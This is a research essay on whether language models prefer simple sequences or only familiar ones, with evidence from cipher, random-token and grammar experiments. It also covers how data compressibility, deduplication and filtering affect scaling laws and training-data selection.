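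The network shouldn't group bytes into fixed blocks. Maliyawala and Lisal's model turns each block of four bytes into one vector, so a string that repeats every 1, 2 or 4 bytes gives the same vector for every block, while a string that repeats every 3 bytes gives three different vectors. An experiment with such a model could find a preference for certain period lengths that comes only from the block size. The flat transformers of Wang, Luo and colleagues avoid this problem, but their extra input vectors for short runs of bytes would be best left out too.

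The experimenter would also have to vary which two byte values represent 0 and 1, and compare regular and irregular strings with equal numbers of each symbol, for the same reasons as with untrained GPT-2. For trained models, the two byte values should rarely occur together in text, or the test would partly measure familiarity.

Such a test would remove the learned vocabulary but would still depend on some human choices about how to encode text. In UTF-8, ten Hindi letters take 30 bytes and ten English letters take 10. The experimenter has to choose the encoding before measuring anything, as with the reference machine. No published test of this kind seems to exist.

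## Is the preference only a copy of the training text?

The preference is partly a copy of the training text. Language models apply a simple rule far more reliably when it is common in their training text, and they may fail on an equally short rule that is rare. But they also continue patterns written in arbitrary tokens, which they can't have memorized as strings. So they learn more than a list of familiar sequences, but not a general preference for short programs.

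Web text is full of counting, squares and repeated lines. According to the objection, a model that has learned how often such text occurs will give it high probability, whatever its program length. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) gives two examples of text that the context alone predicts perfectly: "lorem ipsum" repeated over and over, and a list of DNA sequences in which the sequence number and the clone number both rise by one on each line. Both examples have short descriptions and come from real documents.

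### What the formula test can't separate

The GPT-3 formula test can't rule out this objection. It has eight sequences at the simple end of its scale, and only one of them, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, looks at all unusual. A model that had only counted how often sequences appear on the web would also score this group highest.

A better test would vary rule length and familiarity separately, as in this table.

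| | Common in text | Rare in text |
|---|---|---|
| Short rule | 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 (Fibonacci numbers) | 0, 7, 7, 14, 21, 35, 56 (Fibonacci numbers times 7) |
| No short rule of this kind | 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2 (digits of π) | digits from a lottery machine |

A model that only copies its training text should score the digits of π far above the multiples of 7. A model with a general preference for short rules should score the multiples of 7 almost as high as the Fibonacci numbers, once it has enough terms to identify the rule.

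*Where Induction Runs Out* (Ganeshan, 2026) gives a way to measure rule length for such a test. It counts the bits needed to write down a recurrence, a rule that computes each term from the previous ones, along with its starting terms. The Fibonacci rule takes 22 bits, while a plain list of the first 34 terms takes 759. Starting with 0 and 7 instead of 0 and 1 adds only 4 bits. Ganeshan also found that even with second terms as large as a trillion, a learner that always picks the shortest description still needed exactly seven terms to discover the rule.

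Ganeshan then tested three language models on sequences from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, grouped by how this learner handled them. The models were expected to confidently make up rules where the learner found none, but they gave suitably cautious answers there, and their confident errors were concentrated among the easy sequences. On those, their apparent skill depended on recognising the sequence rather than working out its rule. This supports the objection, though the study is a single-author preprint and measures answers rather than probabilities.

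### Equally simple rules, one common and one rare

Shift ciphers make it easy to hold complexity fixed. A shift cipher replaces each letter with the letter a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, so a shift of 1 turns "How are you?" into "Ipx bsf zpv?". The program is the same for every shift except for one number, but some shifts are much more common in text than others. Internet forums use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers, and explanations of ciphers often use 1, the smallest, or 3, which Julius Caesar used.

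*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on decoding 100 English sentences at each of the 25 possible alphabet shifts. The prompts named the shift and gave an example. GPT-4 decoded 82 percent of the sentences correctly with a shift of 1 and 76 percent with a shift of 3, but only 2 percent with a shift of 2. It got about half right with a shift of 13 and less than 3 percent with every other shift. GPT-3.5 got 21 percent right with a shift of 13 and none with any other.

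Program length can't explain why a shift of 2 is so much harder than shifts of 1 and 3. If anything, it predicts that 2 should be easier than 13, because it is a smaller number and requires less counting. But in a sample of web text, a shift of 13 was about 60 times as common as a shift of 2.

The researchers found the same pattern with other pairs of tasks.

| Task | Common version | GPT-4 accuracy | Rare version | GPT-4 accuracy |
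|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apply a formula to a number | (9/5)x + 32 | 33% | (7/5)x + 31 | 0% |
| Form a word from a list of words | First letters | 76% | Second letters | 3% |
| Encode a sentence | Pig Latin | 39% | The same system with a made-up ending | 13% |
| Sort words | Alphabetical | 80% | Reverse alphabetical | 32% |

The common formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. For an input of 328, the rare formula gives 490.2, but GPT-4 answered 457.6. The two formulas give different outputs for the same input, so the researchers also ran a version that used different inputs to make the correct answers the same. GPT-4 then scored 44 percent on the common formula and still 0 on the rare one.

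Sorting numbers serves as a control. Web text mentions descending order about 1.5 times as often as ascending order, whereas it mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order. GPT-4 sorted numbers with 82 percent accuracy in ascending order and 80 percent in descending order, so direction made little difference when both directions were common.

These experiments measure whether a model can carry out an instruction, not the probability it gives a sequence. They show that familiarity matters a great deal when complexity is held fixed, but they don't rule out a separate effect of complexity.

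### Familiar answers

GPT-4 was also more accurate when the answer was familiar. It correctly decoded text shifted by 13 letters 51 percent of the time when the answer was a normal sentence, but only 13 percent when it was a jumble of unlikely words. In one example with a shift of 12, the right answer was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning," but GPT-4 produced a fluent sentence about being unprepared for the apocalypse.

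In *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), the peer-reviewed version of the study, the researchers explain this with Bayes' rule. The most probable output for a given input is the one that maximises

P(input | output) × P(output).

If only one decoding has a first factor above zero, the second factor, P(output), makes no difference. But a neural network rarely rules out every other decoding. Suppose the correct sentence fits the coded text 100 times as well as a wrong one, but the wrong one is 1,000 times as common in ordinary writing. The wrong sentence is then ten times as probable. A preference for simplicity could also raise P(output) for a simple sentence, so such errors can't show whether the model produced the wrong sentence because it was simple or because it was common.

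### Reasoning models

Reasoning models narrow the gap between common and rare tasks. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on a preview of o1, OpenAI's first model trained specifically to reason step by step. It scored about the same on the common and rare versions of the original tasks, but its scores were often close to 100 percent, which left little room for a difference.

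The difference reappeared on harder inputs. When every word in the list began with "i", o1 was substantially better at sorting it in alphabetical order than in reverse. It decoded text with a cipher shift of 13 or 12 about equally well when the answer was a normal sentence, but did better with 13 when the answer was less likely. Its accuracy on the cipher task ranged from 47 percent for the least probable answers to 92 percent for the most probable.

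The researchers also counted the tokens o1 wrote before answering. It was almost equally accurate at forming words from first letters (100 percent) and from second letters (99.9 percent), but it used far more tokens for the second letters. The difference in tokens was similar for shift ciphers and almost zero for the other three tasks.

Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, used shift ciphers to study models that write out their reasoning. Larger shifts take more steps, but the most common shifts are 1, 3 and 13, so an experimenter can separate the effects of complexity and frequency. Prabhakar et al. found that the probability of the answer still affects these models.

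These models date from 2023 and 2024, and their accuracies are a poor guide to what current models can do. A model that gets every answer right shows no difference in accuracy, so a repeat on current models would do better to compare the probabilities they give to the right answers, or the length of their reasoning.

### The same patterns in arbitrary tokens

Another way to test the objection is to keep the pattern and replace its symbols. Mirchandani, Xia and colleagues (2023) did this in *Large Language Models as General Pattern Machines* with the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few input grids with their outputs, and the solver has to work out the transformation and apply it to a new grid. They wrote the grids as rows of digits and had language models continue the text.

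Text-davinci-003 solved 85 of the 800 puzzles. The researchers then replaced the digits with tokens drawn at random from the model's vocabulary, so that 8 might become "falls" and 6 might become "+#". Over five random sets of tokens, the model still solved an average of 44 puzzles.

The researchers point out that some ARC puzzles may have been in the models' training data. Encoding the puzzles in random tokens reduces this problem, because a model can't have memorized a version invented for the experiment. As a further check, they generated new patterns by combining up to 31 simple operations, such as reversing, swapping and repeating. Text-davinci-003 completed 75 percent of these correctly with ordinary symbols and 58 percent with random tokens.

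So familiar symbols help, but much of the ability remains without them. The 58 percent figure overstates how well the model handles complicated patterns, because one-sixth of the settings only required copying the input and others had sequences of just one or two tokens.

The researchers also found that performance on the generated patterns rose with model size, from 39 percent for Ada to 75 percent for text-davinci-003, although text-davinci-003 had received more training of other kinds. Similarly, Davinci gave simple sequences higher probability than Ada did in the formula test. Memory of particular sequences can't explain the improvement on the generated patterns.

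*Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (2025), a later paper on solving ARC with deep learning, describes this result as limited, since 85 of 800 is only 10.6 percent. But the comparison between 85 and 44 matters more as evidence about familiarity, because only the symbols differed between the two tests.

The trained GPT-2 models provide similar evidence. Their strings used two arbitrary tokens, and a typical pair would seldom have appeared side by side in the training text, let alone in long alternating rows, yet about half the strings from GPT-2 Large were repetitive. Xu and colleagues also found that repeating a sentence of random tokens made its tokens more probable.

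A model also need not have seen a particular string to reproduce it. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), researchers identified sequences that models completed word for word. They then filtered runs of 5, 10, 20 or 50 tokens from those sequences out of the training data, and models trained on the filtered data still completed some of the sequences word for word. A model would be able to do this with text such as the DNA list, because anyone who has seen a few lines can write the next.

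### Rare in training, but simpler

The exact string in a random-token puzzle is new, but its form may be familiar. Web text contains thousands of versions of repeated lines, swapped columns and numbered lists. A model could learn from them that a repeated line usually keeps repeating, whatever its content, without learning anything about short programs in general.

*In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) shows how a model chooses between forms it has learned, using transformers trained on a mixture of two kinds of artificial sequence. In order-1 sequences, the probabilities of the next symbol depend only on the previous symbol, and in order-3 sequences they depend on the previous three. Order-3 rules include those in which only the last of the three symbols matters, so a model could use the order-3 method for both kinds.

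The transformers used the simpler method for the simpler sequences, even when these made up a very small share of the training data. This is the better choice because the simpler rule has fewer contexts to estimate. With three symbols, an order-1 rule has 3 possible contexts and an order-3 rule has 27. In a sequence of 270 symbols, each order-1 context appears about 90 times but each order-3 context only about 10 times, so the model's estimates are much better with the simpler rule. Rarity in training matters comparatively little. If only one training sequence in a hundred is order-1, the simpler rule starts log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, behind. This penalty stays fixed, while the rule's advantage grows with the length of the sequence.

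This is good evidence that a preference for simpler rules can persist when those rules are rare in training. But the transformers had seen order-1 sequences in training, and their behaviour on other kinds was less clear-cut. On order-2 sequences, which were never in the training data, they avoided the order-1 method but did not consistently use either the order-2 or the order-3 method. On order-4 sequences, they used the order-3 method. They therefore chose mostly among the kinds of rules they had been trained on.

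### Simple and complex sentences in equal numbers

An experimenter who writes the training data can also make simple and complex text equally common. In *The Density of Thought*, Kalhan, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026) trained four small GPT-2-type models on artificial sentences with a 67-word vocabulary. They measured a sentence's complexity by the depth of its grammatical tree, in which each word is placed below the word it depends on. Depths ranged from 2 to 8.

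When all seven depths were equally common in training, the models gave slightly too much probability to deep sentences. In another training set, the deepest sentences were four times as common as the shallowest, and in a third the proportions were reversed. The table gives the average mismatch between the models' distribution over depths and that of the training data, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence.

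| Training data | Mismatch |
|---|---|
| All depths equally common | 0.004 |
| Deep sentences four times as common | 0.041 |
| Shallow sentences four times as common | 0.097 |

The researchers conclude that the learning process itself favours complex text. A model that gave every depth the same probability would have a mismatch of about 0.08 to 0.09 in both skewed cases. So the models learned roughly half of the skew toward deep sentences and almost none of the skew toward shallow ones. Most of the error therefore comes from failing to learn the proportions, and a small part comes from a bias toward depth.

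This result is evidence against a preference for shallow sentences, but grammatical depth is a poor measure of program length. "The dog that saw the dog that saw the dog that barked" has a deep grammatical tree but a short description, because it repeats one phrase. The study is also a small preprint, and the largest of these models had 50 million weights.

Kalhan and colleagues also report that existing models, from GPT-2 to Mistral 7B, increasingly favour Wikipedia sentences with deep trees. That comparison is harder to interpret. The paper defines its score as average surprise per token, so a positive gap should mean that deep sentences are less probable, but Kalhan and colleagues interpret it as meaning that they are more probable. Deep sentences are also usually longer, and later words tend to be easier to predict because the model has more context.

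### What the untrained models rule out

Untrained GPT-2 models, which have no training text to copy, showed less than 1 percent of the trained models' preference for short periods.

So the architecture alone can't cause trained models' preference for repetitive strings. But the comparison can't show what kind of learning is responsible, since memorizing common strings and learning a general rule for continuing patterns both require training.

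The repetition dropout experiment showed that most of the repetition in GPT-2's greedy output depends on learned copying. Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks on the output of random programs and showed that such data can teach a preference for shorter programs.

### Are real data simple too?

One reply to the objection is that the distinction between copying the training text and preferring simplicity may not matter much, because real data are simple. If the processes that generate text tend to produce strings with short descriptions, a model that matches the statistics of text will copy that tendency and favour simple strings too.

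Goldblum and colleagues support the premise by compressing ordinary datasets. Using bzip2, a file compressor, they reduced a collection of Amazon reviews to 393 megabytes, including the decompression program. After they shuffled the data at random, the compressed size was 837 megabytes. For LibriSpeech, a collection of recorded speech, the sizes were 8.36 gigabytes before shuffling and 9.69 gigabytes after. Shuffling changes only the order of the symbols, so the extra savings on the original data must come from structure in that order.

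They also argue that different kinds of data share this structure. They took tables from unrelated fields, such as online advertising clicks and airline delays, and turned each row into a small image with one pixel per column. They then trained networks designed for photographs to predict the labels. Neighbouring pixels had no particular relation to each other, so the networks' built-in assumptions about images didn't help, but they still predicted well.

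To explain this, they use a bound on a network's error on new examples. With probability at least 1 − δ,

test error ≤ training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n),

where n is the number of training examples and K is the length in bits of a self-contained description of the trained network. If a network can be compressed to 5,000 bits and has 50,000 training examples, its test error exceeds its training error by at most about 19 percentage points, with 99 percent confidence. For a network that takes 500,000 bits to describe, the bound is above 100 percent and says nothing. The bounds that Goldblum and colleagues calculated were close to the measured test errors, so the networks had found rules with short descriptions that also worked on new data.

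This is a good reason to think that real data have structure that a network can describe briefly, but it doesn't show that data favour short programs at the rate Solomonoff's prior requires. Much of the saving from compression may come from common words and phrases, which are frequent without being simple. Short rules often fail even in a collection of sequences that people found interesting. Ganeshan ran the recurrence learner on 20,000 sequences from the encyclopedia and looked at those whose opening terms fitted a recurrence. About 90 percent of them fitted no recurrence over their full length. Many of these sequences may have short programs of other kinds, as the prime numbers do.

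Copying and a general preference for simplicity also predict different results for strings that are simple but rare in text. Suppose the only 16-symbol binary strings in the training data are constant or alternating. A model that only copies and a model that prefers simplicity in general will both favour those strings, but only the second will give `0011001100110011` a higher probability than a jumbled string of eight 0s and eight 1s.

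The results with random tokens suggest that the preference isn't only copied from the training text, since the models continued regular patterns in symbols that gave them no familiar string to rely on. GPT-4's results with a shift of 2 are evidence for copying, because GPT-4 almost always failed to apply the rule, though it was as short as the rules for 1 and 3. Program length depends on the machine used to measure it, so one could count a shift of 3 as simpler for GPT-4 than a shift of 2 by treating some rules learned in training as part of that machine. Familiarity would then decide what counts as simple, and a simplicity preference would predict nothing that familiarity doesn't.

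The two results may differ because of the training text. Repeated lines occur with so many different words that a model can't store them all, so a general rule for copying saves a lot of storage. Shift ciphers occur mostly in three versions. A table of 26 letters for each takes about 370 bits in total, which is very little for a network with billions of weights, so learning a rule that covers all 25 shifts would save little. If this is right, models should prefer simple sequences most reliably when the training text contains the same kind of pattern with many different contents. An experimenter could test this by training small models on text that contains a rule in three, ten or all 25 versions, and checking when the models begin to apply it to versions they haven't seen.

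## How does the compressibility of training data affect learning and scaling?

Language models learn compressible text more easily, but they learn less from each token of it. In experiments with artificial grammars, models needed far less data when the text compressed well, so for a fixed amount of compute, it was better to use a larger model and less data. Gzip's compression ratio captures part of this effect, but it doesn't distinguish new information from noise.

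### A floor and two power laws

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of text it trains on. According to *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (2025), researchers showed in 2020 that power laws describe the loss of very large models well, and the 2022 study that introduced Chinchilla then found that many earlier models had trained on too little text for their size. The Chinchilla study used the formula

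L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. E is the floor, the loss that remains with unlimited weights and data. In principle it equals the entropy rate of the text, which is the average surprise per token for a perfect predictor.

If the data term, B/D^β, is 0.4 bits and β is 0.3, doubling the data multiplies the term by 2^−0.3, reducing it to about 0.32 bits. Halving the term takes about ten times as much data.

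More compressible text has a lower loss floor, because no compressor can beat the entropy rate on average. But texts with the same floor can have different exponents α and β. For example, a coin that gives heads 11 percent of the time has an entropy of half a bit per symbol. So does a binary source that produces blocks of ten fair coin flips followed by ten symbols that a fixed random table assigns to those flips. A learner gets close to the floor on the coin after a few hundred flips, because it only has to estimate one number. To reach the floor on the blocks, it has to see all 1,024 possible sequences of ten flips at least once, which takes more than 20,000 symbols.

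### Where the data exponent comes from

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) calculates the data exponent from two measurable properties of a text.

A model can learn to use a token n places back only if a statistical link across that distance is detectable in its training data. The link weakens with distance, roughly as n^−c, and the sampling noise that hides it shrinks with the amount of data D, as 1/√D. Setting the two equal gives the longest usable distance, which grows as D^(1/(2c)). The next token also becomes more predictable as the context length n grows, and the gap between its entropy and the floor shrinks roughly as n^−γ. Substituting the longest usable distance for n shows that the loss above the floor falls as D^(−γ/(2c)).

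The researchers measured γ and c on TinyStories, a set of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on Wikipedia articles. The predicted exponents were 0.185 for the stories and 0.141 for Wikipedia. The researchers also trained GPT-2-type transformers from scratch, which improved at rates consistent with both predictions. At the predicted rates, halving the loss above the floor takes about 42 times as much data for the stories and 136 times as much for Wikipedia.

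The predictions have error margins of 0.013 and 0.025, so the gap between the two texts could be partly due to chance. Even the largest datasets in the test allowed the models to use only a few tens of tokens of context, and the researchers leave open whether the theory holds for trillions of training tokens.

If the theory is right, the exponent depends on how quickly two quantities change with distance, so no single measure of compressibility can determine it. Compressed file size, for example, mostly reflects how predictable the text is overall.

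### Grammars of increasing complexity

Even so, compressed size might predict the exponents fairly well in practice. Pandey (2024) tested this in *gzip Predicts Data-dependent Scaling Laws* using probabilistic context-free grammars, which are sets of rewriting rules with probabilities. A program starts with a symbol for a whole sentence and keeps replacing symbols according to randomly chosen rules until only tokens remain.

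Pandey built six grammars. The simplest had a vocabulary of 20 tokens, 3 grammatical categories and at most two rules per category, and the most complex had a vocabulary of 2,000 tokens, 100 categories and up to 100 rules per category. Gzip compressed the sequences from these grammars to between 11 and 61 percent of their original size. Pandey then trained models with 4.2 million to 1.4 billion weights on 100,000 to 100 million tokens from each grammar and fitted the Chinchilla formula to the results.

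The last two columns of the table follow from the fitted exponents. Training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so with a fixed compute budget, a larger model has to train on fewer tokens. At the best split, adding one percent more weights reduces the loss as much as adding one percent more tokens.

| gzip ratio | α (weights) | β (data) | Fitted floor E | Growth in weights for ten times the computing | Growth in tokens |
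|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 1.053 | 1.307 | −0.73 | 3.6 times | 2.8 times |
| 0.23 | 0.881 | 1.064 | −0.26 | 3.5 times | 2.8 times |
| 0.32 | 0.930 | 0.597 | −1.45 | 2.5 times | 4.1 times |
| 0.45 | 0.882 | 0.596 | −1,693 | 2.5 times | 4.0 times |
| 0.60 | 0.559 | 0.140 | 1.17 | 1.6 times | 6.3 times |

Both exponents fell as the data became harder to compress, but β fell much more. Halving the data term takes 1.7 times as much text on the easiest data and about 140 times as much on the hardest. Pandey's rule of thumb is therefore to use extra computing for more weights when the data compress easily and for more text when they don't. The Chinchilla study recommended increasing both at the same rate, so ten times the computing would allow 3.2 times as many weights and 3.2 times as much text.

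Computer code compresses better than ordinary prose, so the rule suggests larger models for code. Pandey estimates that matching StarCoder, a code model, could take 24 percent fewer operations and save about $278,000. This is a rough calculation from the fitted formula, and the paper didn't train such a model to confirm it.

Vocabulary size could have distorted the gzip ratios. If a file stores each token in two bytes, a random sequence from a vocabulary of 20 still shrinks to about 27 percent of its original size. Pandey therefore tested a second set of grammars that all had 300 tokens, and the exponents still fell as the ratio rose. In a third set, the grammars differed widely but had similar ratios, between 0.32 and 0.40, and the exponents barely changed. These controls are good evidence that the gzip ratio reflects something more general than any one property of the grammar.

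A bigger problem is that four of the five fitted floors are negative, which a model's loss can't be. With a floor of −1,693, the formula predicts a negative loss for every model in the experiment. A floor that is too low also makes the exponents too small, because the loss then seems to have further to fall. So we can't tell from this experiment how compressibility changes the floor. The sizes of the exponents are also uncertain, though their downward trend is probably real. Pandey also notes that the results come only from artificial grammars.

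*Uncheatable Eval* (2026) measured how far 80 models could compress 14 categories of text and fitted a power law in model size plus a floor. The size exponent was 0.317 for code and 0.146 for English fiction, so doubling a model's size would remove about 20 percent of the compressed size above the floor for code and about 10 percent for fiction. This gives some support from real text for the direction of Pandey's α. But larger models usually train on more text, and the mix of code and prose varies between companies, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

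### Three corpora

Text that is easy to learn can also be of little use, as a small example shows. Suppose we train a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 on a million tokens. Before training, it guesses uniformly, so its loss is 15.6 bits per token. Suppose also that after training on D tokens of varied articles, its loss on new articles is 3.6 + 12/D^0.15 bits per token. These constants are invented, but they give the untrained loss of 15.6 bits at D = 1.

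| Corpus | Smallest compressed size | Tokens of distinct articles | Loss on new articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| One article of 1,000 tokens, copied 1,000 times | under 0.1% | 1,000 | 7.9 bits |
| 1,000 different articles | 23% | 1,000,000 | 5.1 bits |
| Random tokens | 100% | 0 | 15.6 bits |

The model does best on its own training text when that text is the copied article, because it can soon predict every token. But 999 of the 1,000 copies contain nothing new. The figure of 7.9 bits is optimistic because it assumes that the extra copies do no harm. In practice, the model might memorize the article and do worse on others.

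Random tokens have the largest compressed size, and the model can't learn anything from them. The most useful corpus is moderately compressible, because choosing only the data that is hardest to compress would give us noise, and choosing the data a model fits best would give us repeated text.

### Choosing examples that compress badly

In *Entropy Law*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2024) recommend choosing training data that are hard to compress, provided the average quality stays the same. They define the compression ratio as original size divided by compressed size, the reverse of Pandey's definition, so their "low ratio" means data that are hard to compress.

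The ZIP selection method starts with the examples that compress worst on their own. It compresses each of these together with the examples it has already chosen and keeps those that add the least redundancy. From these it picks a few, one at a time, so that they also overlap little with each other. It repeats these steps until the set is large enough.

The researchers used ZIP to choose 10,000 examples from a pool of 300,000 conversations for fine-tuning, the later stage of training in which a model learns to follow instructions. They gave every other method the same number of tokens. The models answered questions from MT-bench, a test in which another language model grades the answers.

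| How the examples were chosen | Score, Mistral 7B | Score, Llama 3 8B | Tokens per example (Mistral) | Quality rating (Mistral) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 6.85 | 7.16 | 976 | 4.08 |
| Highest training loss | 6.89 | 7.09 | 981 | 4.09 |
| DEITA (a model rates quality and complexity) | 6.82 | 7.11 | 2,048 | 4.03 |
| ZIP | 7.08 | 7.28 | 543 | 4.00 |

ZIP had the highest score with both models. It also scored highest in a later training stage that used preferences between pairs of answers, with 7.42 against 7.33 for random selection. ChatGPT rated the examples about equally across methods, so higher-rated examples don't explain the gain.

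But the gains are small, and ZIP's examples were about half as long as the random ones. With equal numbers of tokens, ZIP's training set had 10,000 conversations and the random set had about 5,600. Seeing more separate questions could help a model even if compressibility made no difference. Comparing ZIP's selection with a random selection of equally short examples would test this.

The "law" also covers only the fine-tuning stages. Yin and colleagues fit its curve to a handful of data selection methods. They also present evidence from successive versions of a company's dataset, but for confidentiality they report only the order of the results.

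### Removing copies

Deduplication removes repeated text, the most extreme form of redundancy. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) found one 61-word advertising passage 61,036 times in C4, a widely used collection of web text. Those copies total about 3.7 million words.

They searched for duplicates in two ways. One method finds passages of at least 50 tokens that are repeated word for word. These made up 7 percent of the tokens in C4 and 19 percent in RealNews, a collection of news articles. The other finds whole documents that are nearly identical, such as flight advertisements that differ only in the cities and dates.

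The researchers then trained GPT-2-type models with 1.5 billion weights on the original C4 and on two deduplicated versions. Deduplication didn't make the models worse at predicting ordinary text, and on Wikipedia it made them slightly better, although they had trained on fewer tokens. It also cut memorization. After one pass through the data, 1.9 percent of the tokens that the model trained on the original C4 generated without a prompt belonged to passages copied from its training text, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 percent for the models trained on deduplicated data. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) confirms the reduction but argues that no deduplication method catches every copy.

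Duplicates shared between training and test data can also make a model look better than it is. Lee and colleagues tested an existing language model, Transformer-XL, on news sentences. Its average surprise was 3.3 bits per token on sentences with a near-copy in its training data and 4.6 bits on the rest.

One result seems to point the other way. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), small models trained on 100 million tokens of deduplicated C4 had a higher loss than models trained on regular C4. Overlap between the training and test text may explain the difference. The test text came from regular C4, and Lee and colleagues found near-copies of training documents in 4.6 percent of C4's test examples. Models that trained on those copies have an advantage on the test.

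### The same documents in a different order

Researchers can also change how repetitive each training sequence is without adding or removing any text. Training programs usually join several documents to fill one sequence, and the model predicts each token from everything before it in the sequence, including unrelated documents. In *Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training*, Zhao, Qu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.3 billion weights on the same 150 billion tokens, arranged into sequences in different ways. The table shows the results for sequences of 2,048 tokens, where accuracy is how well the models classified texts after seeing examples in the prompt.

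| Documents in each sequence | Loss on new documents | Accuracy with examples in the prompt | Zipf coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 3.20 bits | 63.5% | 2.122 |
| From the same source, such as Wikipedia | 3.14 bits | 65.0% | 2.119 |
| Similar documents, matched by shared words | 3.10 bits | 70.9% | 2.107 |
| From the same source, with attention limited to the current document | 3.07 bits | 70.5% | 2.119 |

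The Zipf coefficient measures how unevenly tokens are used within a sequence. A lower value means that certain words cluster, as medical terms do in a medical article. Grouping similar documents made words cluster more within sequences, and the models improved.

The last arrangement had the lowest loss without any extra clustering, because it stopped the models from looking at other documents. Zhao and colleagues conclude that similar documents help mainly because they are less distracting, rather than because they make the sequence more redundant. Even 256 tokens into a new document, about half of the attention in models trained on joined documents still went to an unrelated earlier one. The researchers also warn that outright duplicates may hurt, even though they make a sequence more clustered.

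### Junk data at larger scale

Filtering out repetitive and low-quality text is standard practice, but its value depends on how much computing power is available. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) compared a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, with five filtered versions of it. One filter removed documents with too many repeated lines, paragraphs or phrases and kept 45 percent of the tokens.

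The unfiltered sample gave the worst results when the model was small or trained little, but it beat all five filtered versions when the model had at least 330 million parameters and made enough passes through the data. At every level of compute, at least two other datasets did better than the repetition-filtered one.

The researchers then added two kinds of junk to the training data. Random strings of 10,000 made-up words hurt small models, but the harm shrank as models grew. The other kind was real documents with their words in random order, which still contain information about which words occur together. With up to several times as much shuffled text as original text, the model with 330 million weights eventually did better than when trained on the original sample alone.

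The results fit the three-corpora example if we distinguish what a model learns per token from what it can learn in total. Redundant or noisy text wastes training steps, which matters when computing is scarce. But when a model can go through a limited collection many times, even poor text can add something. Mohri and colleagues found the same pattern in samples of up to 10 billion tokens and models of up to 7 billion parameters. They estimate that an unfiltered collection of 240 trillion tokens could become the best choice at around 10^30 operations, but this extrapolates far beyond their experiments.

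### Compressing the test text

Other research measures how well models compress text they haven't trained on. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared 31 open models' average surprise per character on recent web pages, code and mathematics papers with their average scores on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics. Models that compressed the text better also scored higher, and the relationship was close to a straight line, with a correlation of −0.93 between surprise and score.

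This correlation doesn't show whether training data should be easy or hard to compress. Every model in the comparison was tested on the same text, so the limit on compression was the same for all of them, and the differences in compression came from how much each model had left to learn. The text also has to suit the benchmark. The correlation was much weaker when the researchers used web pages to predict mathematics scores, or code to predict general knowledge. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) argues that code differs enough from natural language to need its own test of the relationship.

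*Predictive Data Selection* (2025) uses the finding to choose training data. It ranks six Llama models by how well they compress each document and checks whether that ranking matches their ranking on benchmarks. Documents where the two rankings match perfectly become positive examples for training a classifier, which then filters the rest. The method favours documents that better models compress better. Random tokens and passages that every model has memorized would fail this test, because no model can predict them better than another.

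### What gzip misses

Gzip starts every file with no knowledge of language. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) notes that universal compressors in general learn a model of the text as they go, whereas a language model has learned in advance. In a short sample of the random-table source described earlier, gzip would find almost no patterns, because fifty blocks contain only about one repeated opening on average. A model that had learned the table could predict half of the symbols.

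Gzip also looks back only 32 kilobytes, so it can't exploit the repetition among the 61,036 copies of the advertising passage unless two of them are that close together. Pandey compressed each training sequence separately, so the ratios couldn't reflect any duplication between sequences. The same limit may affect ZIP, since Yin and colleagues give DEFLATE, the algorithm behind gzip, as their example of a suitable compressor. At about four bytes per token, 32 kilobytes hold only around 15 of ZIP's examples, so a new example might be compared with only those, not the thousands already in the set.

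Gzip finds repeated strings, but a transformer can also exploit redundancy in meaning. If two articles report the same facts in different words, gzip can't use the overlap, while a model that has learned one can predict the other more easily. Compression can also make random text look orderly. Ten thousand made-up words take about 35 kilobytes to store, and a compressor that knows them could shrink the random strings of Mohri and colleagues to about a quarter of their size. That is about the same ratio as for the 1,000 different articles in the example, although the random strings contain no information about English.

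Gzip takes very little compute and is a reasonable way to rank texts of the same kind, such as sequences from related grammars, or to find documents that repeat themselves, but it is a poor measure of how much a model will learn from a text. A more direct measure would be the drop in a model's loss on other documents after it trains on the text. Copies of text the model already knows and random strings would both score near zero. But this measure requires a training run for every candidate text, which is why researchers keep returning to compressors.
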